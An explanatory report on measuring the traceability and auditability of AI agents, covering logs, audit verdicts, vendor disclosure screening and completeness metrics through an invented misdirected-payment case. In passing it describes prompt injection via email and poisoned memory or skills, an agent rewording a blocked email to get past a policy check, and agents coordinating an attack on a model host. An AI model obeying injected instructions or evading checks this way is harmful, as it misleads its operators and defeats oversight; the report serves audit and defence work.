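# Scoring AI agents on traceability and auditability alongside capability

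## The record an agent leaves and the questions it must answer

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it call tools and act over many steps. An agent can return text like a chatbot, but it can also query a database, change a file, send an email or pay a bill, and what it does next depends on what the last step returned. Buyers mostly compare agents by capability scores, which measure how many benchmark tasks an agent completes. These scores do not measure traceability, the degree to which an investigator can follow an outcome back to the inputs and steps that produced it. Investigators need traceability to work out which input, component or decision caused an agent to do something wrong.

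### Model, harness and trace

The model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. The harness, which is the code around the model, does everything else. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools, shortens its history and manages its memory. When the model's output contains a tool request, the harness runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt, and this repeats until the task ends. Memory here is text that the harness stores outside the model and can retrieve in a later run, so something the agent read in March can affect what it does in April.

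Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The harness matters even more for traceability, because the model itself keeps no record of a run. The only record is what the harness, or the services it called, wrote down.

The trace, or log, is the stored record of one run. It covers inputs, model outputs, tool calls, results and approvals. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including the filters and parsing code in the harness. In one of its examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the harness showed it only some of the error messages in the terminal. An investigator with only the model's replies would probably blame the model rather than the harness.

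### What a pass mark keeps

Agent benchmarks share a basic structure. Anthropic's guide defines a task as a test with set inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at it, and a grader as the logic that scores the attempt. Many graders check only the outcome, meaning the state of the environment when the trial ends. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. This is a sensible way to measure capability because it doesn't rely on the agent's claims and lets the agent choose its own method. But the published score then records only whether each trial passed or failed, not the steps the agent took.

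*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes a case from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A customer with seven flight reservations asks the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancels the right two and scores a perfect 1.0. It never rechecks the reservations to confirm that the cancellations went through, even though a tool call can fail without any visible error. The paper's checking tool gave the same trial 85 out of 100, though most of what it flagged was trivial, such as a remark that the itinerary now made more sense.

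Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested three models on the earlier τ-bench and judged that 27 to 78 percent of the reported successes hid a breach of procedure. Their standard was strict, since a breach on any of six dimensions disqualified a run, and the judge was itself a language model. Scoring can also fail a run that deserved to pass. Anthropic describes a trial that its Opus 4.5 model failed even though it found a loophole in an airline's policy and served the customer better than the expected answer would have.

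These studies test whether an agent behaved properly, not whether its actions can be traced, and they were possible only because the test environment recorded every step. An agent can break rules and still leave an excellent record, or follow every rule in a product that stores almost nothing. The buyer of such a product will discover that the records are missing when something goes wrong.

### The misdirected invoice

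In an invented case, a company's accounts department uses an agent to sort its mail and pay suppliers. An email that appears to come from a regular supplier gives new bank details, and the agent writes the new account number into the supplier record in its memory. Company rules require the agent to take bank details from this record and never from an invoice, an ordinary precaution against forged invoices. When a genuine invoice from the supplier arrives some weeks later, the agent follows the rules and sends the payment to a stranger's account.

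The paying run contains eight policy-relevant actions, that is, actions the company must be able to account for:

1. The agent reads the invoice.
2. It retrieves the supplier record from memory.
3. It checks the purchase order, which matches.
4. It attempts the payment, and a spending limit blocks it.
5. It asks a manager for approval.
6. It receives the approval.
7. It pays.
8. It emails a confirmation.

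A grader that checked for a matching purchase order, an approval and a completed payment would pass this run. A stricter grader that compared account numbers would fail it, and would give the same mark to an agent that had mistyped a digit.

Both halves of the story have real precedents. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant leak confidential data. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it, but the public advisories left out what an outsider would need to establish why the assistant complied. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, and found an add-on skill that told the agent to edit its long-term memory file. A compromised skill could edit the same file to influence every later session.

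Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups, and the loss in the invoice case may have had causes in all three. The email is a contextual factor, a condition in the agent's surroundings. The harness design, which let an unverified message overwrite a supplier's bank details, is a system factor. If the invoice showed the supplier's true account number and the model overlooked the mismatch, that was a cognitive error, a term they use for observable flaws in behaviour without assuming a humanlike mind. Each cause needs a different fix, so an investigation that stops at the first one may leave the company vulnerable to a similar email.

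### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is their goal, and it means that an auditor can tell whether the agent kept to the rules and, if it did not, who or what was to blame. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. In the invoice case, auditing begins when the supplier complains, but the system had to be auditable on the day of the payment, because no later analysis can restore a detail that was never logged and left no other trace.

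The authors write the result of a sound audit as a verdict with five parts,

$$V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$$

where $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ the context in which it occurred, $\nu$ the finding that it complied with or violated a stated policy, $r$ the responsible component or chain of components, and $\sigma$ the protection on the supporting record. Here $s$ is the payment and $c$ includes the blocked attempt and the approval that followed. The context is easy to lose. Nian and colleagues describe an agent whose first email a policy check blocks and whose second, reworded, a human approves. If the log holds only the final sending, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the rule. They attach metrics to each of the five parts.

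Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is nearly true by definition as they use the terms. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines accountability more broadly, to include identifiable actors, bodies that can question them and possible consequences, all supported by records. In that sense, a court could hold the company accountable by ordering it to pay its supplier, even if nobody knew how the account number changed. But the company still wouldn't know whether to replace the agent or clean out its memory.

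Traceability predates AI agents, and standards define it differently. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) compares two definitions. The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items, especially where one precedes the other. A security control from NIST, the US standards institute, is narrower and requires a path from each security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf it happened. A record linking the misdirected payment to the accounts department could fully satisfy the NIST control even if nobody discovered the email.

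Observability, a neighbouring field, produces evidence that looks similar to an audit record. It is the practice of watching a running system, usually through dashboards of prompts, tool calls and errors, so that the operator knows that something is happening. Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can do this well and still omit approvals, the caller's identity or any protection against later editing, all of which an auditor needs.

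Interpretability is the study of a model's internal mechanisms. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from explainability, which means giving reasons that a user can understand. Interpretability research might one day show why the model overlooked a mismatched account number, but it could not show who sent the email. Asking the agent for its reasons, or reading the reasoning it wrote before acting, also settles little. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep that written reasoning as evidence, but they warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

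### What an investigator asks

The five-part verdict does not separately cover whether the case can be run again or how long the evidence lasts. *NovaFabric* (2026), a description of a recording tool by its own developers, partly fills this gap. It lists questions that follow every incident, including whether anyone can inspect or reproduce the run later, given that model providers change their models without notice. The combined list for the invoice follows.

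| Question | What the investigator needs | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and in what order? | All eight actions, including the blocked attempt | Log completeness |
| Did it keep to the rules? | The limit in force, and what the manager saw before approving | Log completeness, in the detail of each entry |
| Where did the wrong account number come from? | A path from the payment through the supplier record to the email | Provenance |
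| Which component or person was responsible? | Enough evidence to tell a harness fault from a model error or a careless approval | Traceability, tested by fault injection |
| Would a correct supplier record have prevented the loss? | A second run with only that record changed | Replayability |
| Has anyone altered the log since? | A means of detecting later edits | Integrity |
| Does the evidence from weeks ago still exist, and who may read it? | The log of the run that wrote the memory | Retention |

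Provenance is the hard question here. A perfect trace of the paying run shows only that memory returned a certain account number. The email belongs to another run, weeks earlier, with its own trace. Unless the supplier record points to its source and the older trace still exists, an investigator can have all eight actions in full detail and still not know why the money went to the wrong account.

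### From flight recorders to a principle for agents

The idea of a machine that keeps evidence for investigators comes from aviation. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) dates the flight data recorder to 1958, when larger aircraft began to carry it; modern versions record more than 1,000 parameters. A technical standard for recorders in road vehicles followed in 2004. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, and the 2022 paper turned the proposal into a draft standard. The box stores the robot's sensor readings, movements and decisions, ideally with the reasons for those decisions. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so that the box cannot affect the robot's behaviour.

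The analogy to crash recorders fits the invoice less well because these recorders keep only recent data. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a flight recorder typically holds 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's recorder as little as 30 seconds, after which new data overwrites the old. That is tolerable for a crash, which is obvious when it happens and has mostly recent causes, but a payment to the wrong account can go unnoticed, and its cause may be weeks old.

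Work on agent auditability also draws on earlier documentation practices. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short structured documents that accompany a machine-learning model, and Nian and colleagues present their "Auditability Card" for agents as an extension of the practice. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) asked standards bodies to develop audit trail requirements for safety-critical AI and noted that none existed yet.

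*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to agents that act through software. It examines identifiers that mark an agent's actions as its own, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. It treats monitoring separately from logging, since a filter can stop a harmful action without storing a record of it. Some harms surface late, so logs may have to outlast the agent that produced them. The paper also presents the main objection to these measures, which is that if agents do a large part of people's business, a record of the agent is close to a record of the person, and governments or companies could abuse it. For that reason, the paper does not call for immediate adoption.

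*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) concludes that evidence about agents should not come only from records those agents can access and change. It cites an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research into an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

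The 2026 Singapore Consensus is a statement of research priorities that grew out of a scientific meeting in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents makes auditability one of ten principles. The report defines this as a requirement that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards, and it divides the duties between those who build agents and those who deploy them. The phrase "authorised parties" does not settle who qualifies. In the invoice case, the company would want to be an authorised party, but if the log sits on the vendor's servers, whether it qualifies depends on the contract.

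## Screening products from what their makers publish

Before signing a contract or running a test, a buyer can read what each vendor publishes about its product's logs. The buyer writes a list of questions, searches the documentation for answers and scores each answer by a fixed rule. This is the easiest way to compare agents, because it requires no access to the product or help from the vendor. But it measures disclosure, or how much the vendor has written about its logs, which can differ from what the product records. A vendor may describe its log at length even though the log misses half of the agent's actions, or may never mention an excellent log.

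### The AI Agent Index

Academic researchers have screened the agent market this way twice. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) covered 67 systems and found public documentation for 70.1 percent of them and public code for 49.3 percent. The second edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covered fewer products in more depth, with 45 fields for each of 30 products as of 31 December 2025.

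The final list has 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, chosen from 95 candidates. Each was a general-purpose product that the public could use, that could do most of a task alone, and that had either many users or a prominent developer. The list excludes tools for a single trade, so someone buying an agent that only pays invoices would have to screen it themselves.

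Seven of the authors annotated the products. Each took particular fields across all 30, which kept the standard for any one question fairly constant. They read documentation, websites, papers and policies, and opened accounts or demos where they could, but ran no experiments. A second annotator reviewed every entry and disagreed with the first on 37 of the 1,350 fields. The authors then gave the companies four weeks to correct the drafts. Only 23 percent replied, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

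The best-known result is that 135 of 240 safety-related fields, eight for each of the 30 products, had no public information. Only 92 of the other 1,110 fields were blank, so vendors describe their products far more readily than their safety work. But the 135 blanks are weak evidence about traceability, because the eight fields cover matters such as guardrails, outside testing and bug bounties. One of them lists known incidents, and a blank there may mean that none are known. The evidence on logs is in a different category, called autonomy and control.

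### What the Index found about logs

One field in that category records how users can see an agent's actions, live or in a recording. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 products provide detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and another six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. For many enterprise platforms, the researchers could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A second field covers usage monitoring, and 12 products offer none or only warn users who reach a usage limit. Capability is no better documented, since only nine of the 30 products report benchmark results.

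Being able to watch an agent's actions is also less useful than having a log of them, because a live display may leave no record when the user closes the window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information in all eight safety fields. Yet its entry lists a summarised chain of thought and a to-do list under traces, and how much of the model's context the user has filled under usage monitoring. A buyer could not learn from this entry whether an investigator would find a record of last month's file changes. None of the 45 fields covers how long logs last or whether anyone can alter them.

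For platforms where customers build their own agents, the annotators assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily configure, so a buyer needs to check whether tracing is on by default.

The Index also reports that ChatGPT Agent was the only product that signed its web requests cryptographically. A signature lets the receiving website verify where a request came from, which provides evidence outside the vendor's log. If the invoice agent paid through a bank's website and signed its requests, the bank could confirm that the payment order came from the agent and not from someone with a stolen password.

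### "None found" and "none"

Staufer and colleagues use "None found" where they found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that a feature is absent. The difference matters to a buyer because a product marked "None found" may still have the feature. The AI Agent Index's *Agentforce* entry, which covers Salesforce's platform for building business agents, has "None found" for both traces and usage monitoring. But Salesforce (2025) had announced on 20 November, six weeks before the cut-off date, that the platform logs user inputs, agent responses, reasoning steps, model calls and guardrail checks. The annotator, the reviewer and an automated check with a language model all seem to have missed the announcement.

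The announcement is marketing and does not prove that the log is complete. For example, its list of logged items does not mention human approvals. But the announcement does show that a blank field can reflect a failed search, so a screener should treat "none found" as missing data and report a range. Ten products had detailed traces and six had only summaries. If the other 14 are treated as unknown, the number with detailed traces is between 10 and 24.

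Information can also end up in an unexpected field. In the AI Agent Index, the trace field for ServiceNow, another enterprise platform, records only that the agent shows some reasoning and data sources. The decision log appears under usage monitoring, so a buyer who read only the trace field would miss it. The emergency stop field repeats the trace field word for word, apparently by mistake. The annotators' disagreement rate of under 3 percent is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because the second annotator reviewed existing answers and probably caught fewer errors than someone answering independently would have.

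Entries also go out of date. In June 2026 the home page of the AI Agent Index was still headed "Updated 2025 Edition", and no later edition seems to exist. By then, Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* described how to download a whole session, including messages, model calls and actions, as a single file. OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, a help page for developers, describes session logs that show an agent's turns, tool calls and subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). A buyer in late 2026 should use the Index as a list of questions and look up the current answers.

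Published code is another source. Seven of the 30 products have an open-source harness, although the annotators read only the documentation for these. Nian and colleagues explain that a program can scan such code before anyone runs it and flag, for example, an email tool that writes no structured log entry. Their scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, mostly tools that accept unchecked input from the model. Nian and colleagues treat these weaknesses as indirect evidence of poor auditability and leave open whether a scan can directly predict what a log will lack.

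### Scoring twelve benchmark papers

The Index describes products but does not grade them. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored disclosure numerically in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two reports that gave the same model scores about ten points apart on the same coding benchmark, and after an afternoon of reading they still could not decide which to cite. The reports had used different harnesses, one of which had since changed.

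Their audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so it measures how well a reader can reconstruct an evaluation. It does not measure whether a customer can reconstruct a payment. But its scoring method would suit vendor documents too. Each field gets 0 if the information is absent, 0.5 if it is partial and 1 if it is disclosed, and the overall score is the plain average of the fields that apply:

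$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad d_i \in \{0,\ 0.5,\ 1\}$$

The scoring was meant to take about an hour per paper. It covered eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, in which a model answers fixed questions without using tools.

| Field | Main requirements for full marks | Agent mean | Static mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, set of tasks and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
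| Harness specification | Harness version, tools, stopping rule and a fixed copy of the test environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Sampling method and number of attempts per task | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, money or time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failure breakdown | Named types of failure, with counts, tied to tasks | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the agents or identified its test environment by a digest, a code computed from the software's exact contents. Several gave only a name tag, which can later point to different software. The harness field matters most to a buyer because a published capability score may come from a different harness than the one being sold.

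In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's data, leaving out the harness field lowers the agent mean slightly, to 0.36, because the agent papers scored even lower on cost and failure breakdown than on the harness field. This contradicts their suggestion that the field, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, pulls the agent average down.

One person scored the papers in a single pass, and by the authors' estimate, a second scorer could change two or three marks. Changing one mark by half a point shifts a paper's score by about 0.1 but the agent mean by only about 0.01. The gap between the two groups would therefore remain despite such disagreements, but a close ranking of individual papers might change. AgentBench scored highest of the agent papers, at 0.70. It would have scored 0.60 under a stricter reading of its inference settings, or 0.80 with partial credit for its rough count of model calls.

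The single scorer was not fully consistent either. The paper for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, states its sampling method and that each model made one attempt per task. It received 0.5 for inference settings because it did not name the software that ran one of its models. AgentBench left out the same detail and received 1. A written codebook didn't prevent the inconsistency, but it let readers spot it. A buyer who compares vendors should have two people score the same documents separately, with a quotation to support every mark, and publish both sets of marks along with the average.

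### The Auditability Card

Unlike those two exercises, the Auditability Card was designed around the questions that follow an incident. Nian and colleagues propose it as a short form with six questions, the first five of which match the five parts of their audit verdict. They want benchmarks to require the card alongside task performance, and papers that claim an agent is safe or ready for use to include one. They also suggest that agent frameworks generate part of the card automatically from their settings.

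The following card is for the invoice agent, with invented answers of the kind that a vendor might give.

| Question | Vendor's answer | What remains open after the misdirected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Every tool call, with its arguments, result and time | Whether a memory lookup or a blocked payment counts as a tool call |
| Which phases of a run does the record cover? | Completed runs, errors and approvals | Whether the log shows that the spending limit blocked the payment before the manager approved it |
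| Which policies can a program check from the record? | Spending limits and approval rules | Whether an unverified email may change a supplier's bank details |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The agent and the user account behind each call | Which earlier run changed the supplier record, and why |
| What protects the record from modification? | "Logs are stored securely" | Whether the vendor's staff could edit an entry unnoticed |
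| What happens when logs are missing or detached? | No answer | Whether the bank's records and the company's mail server could fill the gap |

The fourth answer would do the most harm in this case. It is specific and may be true, but it identifies who made the payment, not the email that led to it. Like the verdict, the card has no separate questions about replay or retention, so a buyer would need to add both.

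The authors illustrate the card with Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The completed card gives a precise answer on integrity, which is that Aegis signs its records and links them cryptographically so that later edits show. It also discloses that Aegis has no built-in recovery for missing logs. Several of the authors also built Aegis, and they acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and from open-source projects. It is unknown whether commercial vendors would fill in the card as frankly.

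### Two marks for each answer

Suppose that a buyer scores the invoice card for disclosure on the scale from the benchmark audit. A specific answer gets 1, a vague one 0.5 and a blank 0. The answers on actions, policies and responsibility are specific, those on phases and protection are vague, and the last is missing. The score is

$$D = \frac{1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0}{6} \approx 0.67$$

Suppose the vendor rewrites its last two answers to admit that administrators can edit the log without leaving any sign and that it cannot recover missing entries. The score rises to 0.92 because both answers are now specific, even though the product has not changed and the buyer now knows that its log is easy to falsify. Lowering the score for these admissions would instead reward vague answers.

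Giving each answer two marks avoids this problem. The disclosure mark is for whether the answer is specific enough to test, and the adequacy mark is for whether it would meet the buyer's needs if it were true. After the rewrite, the answer on protection gets 1 for disclosure and 0 for adequacy. "Logs are stored securely" gets 0.5 for disclosure and no adequacy mark until the vendor explains what it means.

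A buyer can usually act on an unfavourable answer at once, because a vendor has little reason to invent a weakness. If an editable log is unacceptable, for example, the buyer can drop a product whose vendor admits to one. Favourable answers still need testing, even when the form is filled in automatically, which reduces exaggeration. The benchmark audit comes with a program that checks whether a disclosure form has the right fields and types of value, but according to the audit, the program would accept an absurd sampling temperature of 999. Likewise, a card generated from a product's settings would show that logging was on, but not that the log recorded the blocked payment.

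The strongest objection to screening is that it favours companies with good technical writers, and that vendors could learn to write for the score. This is a problem if the score decides the purchase. It matters less if the buyer uses screening to rule out products whose vendors admit something unacceptable, ask vendors about the blanks, and choose which claims to test on the remaining products. The buyer can also use wording from the published answers in a contract. For the invoice agent, the first claim to test is that the log records every tool call. The buyer can do this in a trial account by paying one invoice that exceeds the spending limit and comparing the log with the eight actions the agent took.

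## Measuring how complete the log is

Suppose the buyer runs this test and finds seven of the eight actions in the log, with the blocked payment missing. That score doesn't reflect what each entry contains. An entry for the payment might omit the account number, or an entry for the approval the manager's name. Completeness therefore needs several measures, all of which depend on the questions people need to answer from the log.

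### Working back from the questions

Nian and colleagues propose a framework with five dimensions, one for each part of their audit verdict. Four cover what an auditor can tell from the log: what the agent did (action recoverability), in what context (lifecycle coverage), whether it followed the rules (policy checkability), and who or what was behind each action (responsibility attribution). Nian and colleagues measure these four by completeness. The fifth, evidence integrity, is whether the auditor can trust the log, and they grade it by level of protection.

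The paper argues that a log can fail on any one dimension while passing on the rest, so none of the five is redundant. It considers adding timeliness and privacy, but treats timeliness as part of policy checkability and privacy as a limit on what a log may hold. It does not prove that five dimensions are enough.

A buyer can work out what a log must contain by listing the questions that would follow an incident and turning each into a rule that a program could check. For example, "Was the payment properly approved?" becomes "an approval comes before any payment above 10,000 euros". The log must hold every detail the program needs to check these rules. Nian and colleagues call such rules structural policies. Their framework does not cover rules that require a judgement about meaning, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

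The company in the invoice case might have four structural rules:

| Rule | Details needed to check it | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank details come from the supplier record | Account number in the record, account number paid | Yes |
| The payment matches a purchase order | Amount ordered, amount paid | Yes |
| A payment above 10,000 euros follows an approval in the same run | Amount paid, times of approval and payment | Yes |
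| The approver is a manager who did not place the order | Names of the approver and of the person who placed the order | Approver's name missing |

Nian and colleagues define the list of policy-relevant actions separately from the rules. Otherwise, a company with a single rule about payments could leave the memory lookup off its list and never notice that the log omits it.

For each action, the buyer then lists the smallest set of details from which someone could reconstruct its outward effect. Different actions may need different details, but the same five will do for all eight actions here. They are the type of action, the time, the inputs, the result and the actor, meaning who or what carried out the action and on whose behalf. The trial log holds the following:

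| Action | Phase | Required fields in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the invoice | Preparation | All five |
| Retrieves the supplier record | Preparation | All five |
| Checks the purchase order | Preparation | All five |
| Attempts the payment and is blocked | First attempt | No entry |
| Asks a manager for approval | Approval | Type and time |
| Receives the approval | Approval | Type and time |
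| Pays | Payment | All five |
| Emails a confirmation | Notification | Type and time |

### Actions and their details

The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of policy-relevant actions about which the log holds any information at all. If $S_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the set of policy-relevant actions and $\hat{F}(s)$ is the set of fields that the log holds about action $s$, then

$$\mathrm{ACR} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{\mathrm{rel}} : \hat{F}(s) \neq \emptyset\}|}{|S_{\mathrm{rel}}|} = \frac{7}{8} = 0.875$$

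Record fidelity (RF) is the average share of required fields among the actions that the log does cover. With $S_{\mathrm{cov}}$ for the covered actions and $F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)$ for the fields that action $s$ requires,

$$\mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\mathrm{cov}}|} \sum_{s \in S_{\mathrm{cov}}} \frac{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) \cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)|} = \frac{4 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.4}{7} \approx 0.74$$

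Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that records a database call but omits the query and the data returned. The log covers the action, but nobody could reconstruct the action from it. A log containing only such entries would have a coverage of 1 and a fidelity near 0. In the invoice log, an investigator can see when the approval arrived, but not who gave it or which account number the manager saw.

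The coverage rate also depends on which runs the buyer tests. A payment below the limit takes only five actions, because nothing blocks it and nobody has to approve it. If one payment in 50 exceeds the limit, 50 payments involve 253 actions, and a log that misses every blocked attempt still scores 252/253, or 0.996. Reporting coverage separately for each type of action would show that coverage of blocked attempts is 0.

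### Phases of the run

A phase is an unbroken stretch of steps with the same role in the run, such as seeking approval. Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) is the share of phases that an auditor can identify from the log. Gap burden (GB) is the total size of the phases that the auditor cannot identify, in steps or in time:

$$\mathrm{LPC} = \frac{\text{phases observed}}{\text{phases in the run}} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8 \qquad \mathrm{GB} = \sum_{I\ \text{not observed}} |I| = 1\ \text{step}$$

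Nian and colleagues use both because phases vary in length. A log with a phase coverage of 0.9 might be missing one step or a thousand.

The invoice log is missing only one step, but that step was the agent's initial attempt to pay without approval. An auditor can't infer the failed attempt from the approval request, because an agent that checked the limit before paying would have left the same entries.

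Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that when a log shows no failed attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether there was none or the log missed it. They regard this as an open problem, though markers at the start and end of each phase might settle it.

### Rules the log cannot settle

When an auditor checks a rule against a log, the answer may be that the agent complied, that it violated the rule, or that the log does not hold enough information to decide. Nian and colleagues write an undecidable result as $\bot$. The structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) is the share of rules that the auditor can decide either way. For a set of rules $\Pi$ and a log $L$,

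$$\mathrm{SPDR} = \frac{|\{\pi \in \Pi : \pi(L) \neq \bot\}|}{|\Pi|} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75$$

The rule about the approver is undecidable. The agent complied with the other three, including the rule on bank details, since it paid the account in the supplier record, even though that record was wrong. A high rate therefore means only that the log is enough to check compliance with the rules the company thought to write. A rule that someone must verify every change of bank details would have addressed the cause of the loss. But the change happened weeks before the run that made the payment, so that run's log can't show whether anyone verified it, and adding the rule would lower the rate to 0.6. A company with no rules scores 1 by convention.

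Nian and colleagues also prove a short proposition about undecidable rules. Let $F_\pi$ be the fields that a rule $\pi$ requires, and let $S_\pi$ be the steps whose entries could supply them. If the log lacks one of those fields for every one of those steps, nobody can decide the rule:

$$\exists f \in F_\pi \ \text{such that}\ f \notin \hat{F}(s)\ \text{for all}\ s \in S_\pi \;\Longrightarrow\; \pi(L) = \bot$$

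To decide whether the rule was followed, an auditor needs each required field to appear in at least one of the relevant entries. If a field is missing from every entry, combining the entries cannot supply it, so the auditor cannot decide.

This is not a deep result, by the paper's own account, but it has large practical consequences. If a log's format has no place for the approver's name, nobody can check any rule that depends on it, such as a rule that the approver must be a manager, must not have placed the order, or must not approve more than ten payments a day. Logging more payments in the same format would not help, but adding a field for the name would make all of these rules checkable for future runs.

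The proposition does not guarantee the converse. If the log names the approver of Monday's payment but not of Tuesday's, the approver field appears in the log, but the rule is still undecidable for Tuesday. The proposition also assumes that any verdict needs every required field, which is too strict for some violations. If a rule demands both a matching purchase order and a director's approval, an entry showing that the order did not match is enough to establish a violation, even if the log never names the director.

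### The chain of responsibility

Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of policy-relevant actions for which the log gives the whole chain of responsibility, from the component that carried out the action back to the person or department that started the task. If $\rho(s)$ is the true chain for action $s$ and $\hat{\rho}(s)$ is the part that an auditor can recover, working back from the component that acted, then

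$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{|\{s \in S_{\mathrm{rel}} : |\hat{\rho}(s)| = |\rho(s)|\}|}{|S_{\mathrm{rel}}|} = \frac{3}{8} = 0.375$$

The log gives full chains for reading the invoice, looking up the supplier and checking the order, all of which the agent did for the accounts department. The chain for the payment is incomplete because the log does not name the manager who approved it. If the company did not count approvers as part of the chain, the score would rise to 0.5. Actions without an entry count as failures in attribution completeness but do not affect record fidelity.

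A chain with one missing link scores the same as no chain, so Nian and colleagues also report the average length of the recovered chains. Full chains are hard to record. The group's own Aegis program records the component that made each call and the session it belonged to, but not everyone who delegated the task before that.

### Thresholds and shallow entries

Nian and colleagues set a minimum for each measure except gap burden, which has a maximum. A run is auditable only if it meets all of these limits and a minimum level of integrity, so a strong result on one measure cannot make up for a weak result on another.

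Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set the minimums, which they list among the limitations of their work. With a minimum of 0.7 for coverage, fidelity, phases and rules, the invoice log passes on all four, but with a minimum of 0.8 it fails on fidelity and rules. They cite no evidence linking either figure to an investigator's chances of finding the cause of a failure.

A buyer can avoid part of this problem by not relying on averages for the most important actions. For example, it could require a complete entry for every payment, approval and change to memory, and accept less complete entries for routine lookups. Deciding what to require is still a judgement, but the buyer can justify each field by citing the rule that requires it.

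Coverage is also easy to inflate. Suppose the vendor adds an entry for the blocked attempt that records only the action type. Action coverage and phase coverage both rise to 1, and the gap burden falls to 0. Fidelity falls from 0.74 to about 0.68 because the new entry has only one of the five required fields. A buyer who looked only at coverage would think the log was complete.

Reporting fidelity next to coverage exposes shallow entries, but fidelity has a flaw of its own. It fell in this example even though an investigator now has more information than before. The vendor could even raise fidelity from its original 0.74 to 1 by deleting the three thin entries. Multiplying the two measures, which Nian and colleagues do not do, solves this problem:

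$$\mathrm{ACR} \times \mathrm{RF} = \frac{1}{|S_{\mathrm{rel}}|} \sum_{s \in S_{\mathrm{rel}}} \frac{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) \cap \hat{F}(s)|}{|F_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)|}$$

The product is the average share of required fields filled in across all policy-relevant actions, counting an action with no entry as zero. It is 0.65 for the original log, about 0.68 with the extra entry, and 0.5 after the deletions.

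None of these formulas tests whether a field is correct, so an entry that gives the approver as "system" would count as complete. They also don't define what counts as one action. If the agent opens the invoice as ten separate pages and the log has an entry for each, coverage rises to 16/17, or 0.94, even though the blocked payment is still missing. So the buyer should settle the list of actions before seeing the log.

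### Finding out what the log left out

The invoice example assumes that the buyer knows the agent took eight actions. In practice, the buyer has to count the actions without relying on the log, because the log doesn't show what it missed. Ordinary monitoring has the same problem, described in *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) by OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, and one data transfer can silently drop events while every service stays available.

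*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on agent records and related topics. It describes trace completeness as the share of the actual steps, and of the relations between them, that the trace contains. The survey found no agreed definition in these works and no established way to determine how many steps and relations actually occurred. Nian and colleagues' formulas are therefore one group's proposal rather than a standard. They are also narrower than the survey's description, since they mostly count actions and fields rather than relations between steps.

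The survey's catalogue of benchmarks doesn't include a ready-made test either. None of its 25 entries captures all five of these: user requests, tool calls, memory reads and writes, messages between agents, and changes to outside systems. The survey covers works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed a suitable measure or benchmark.

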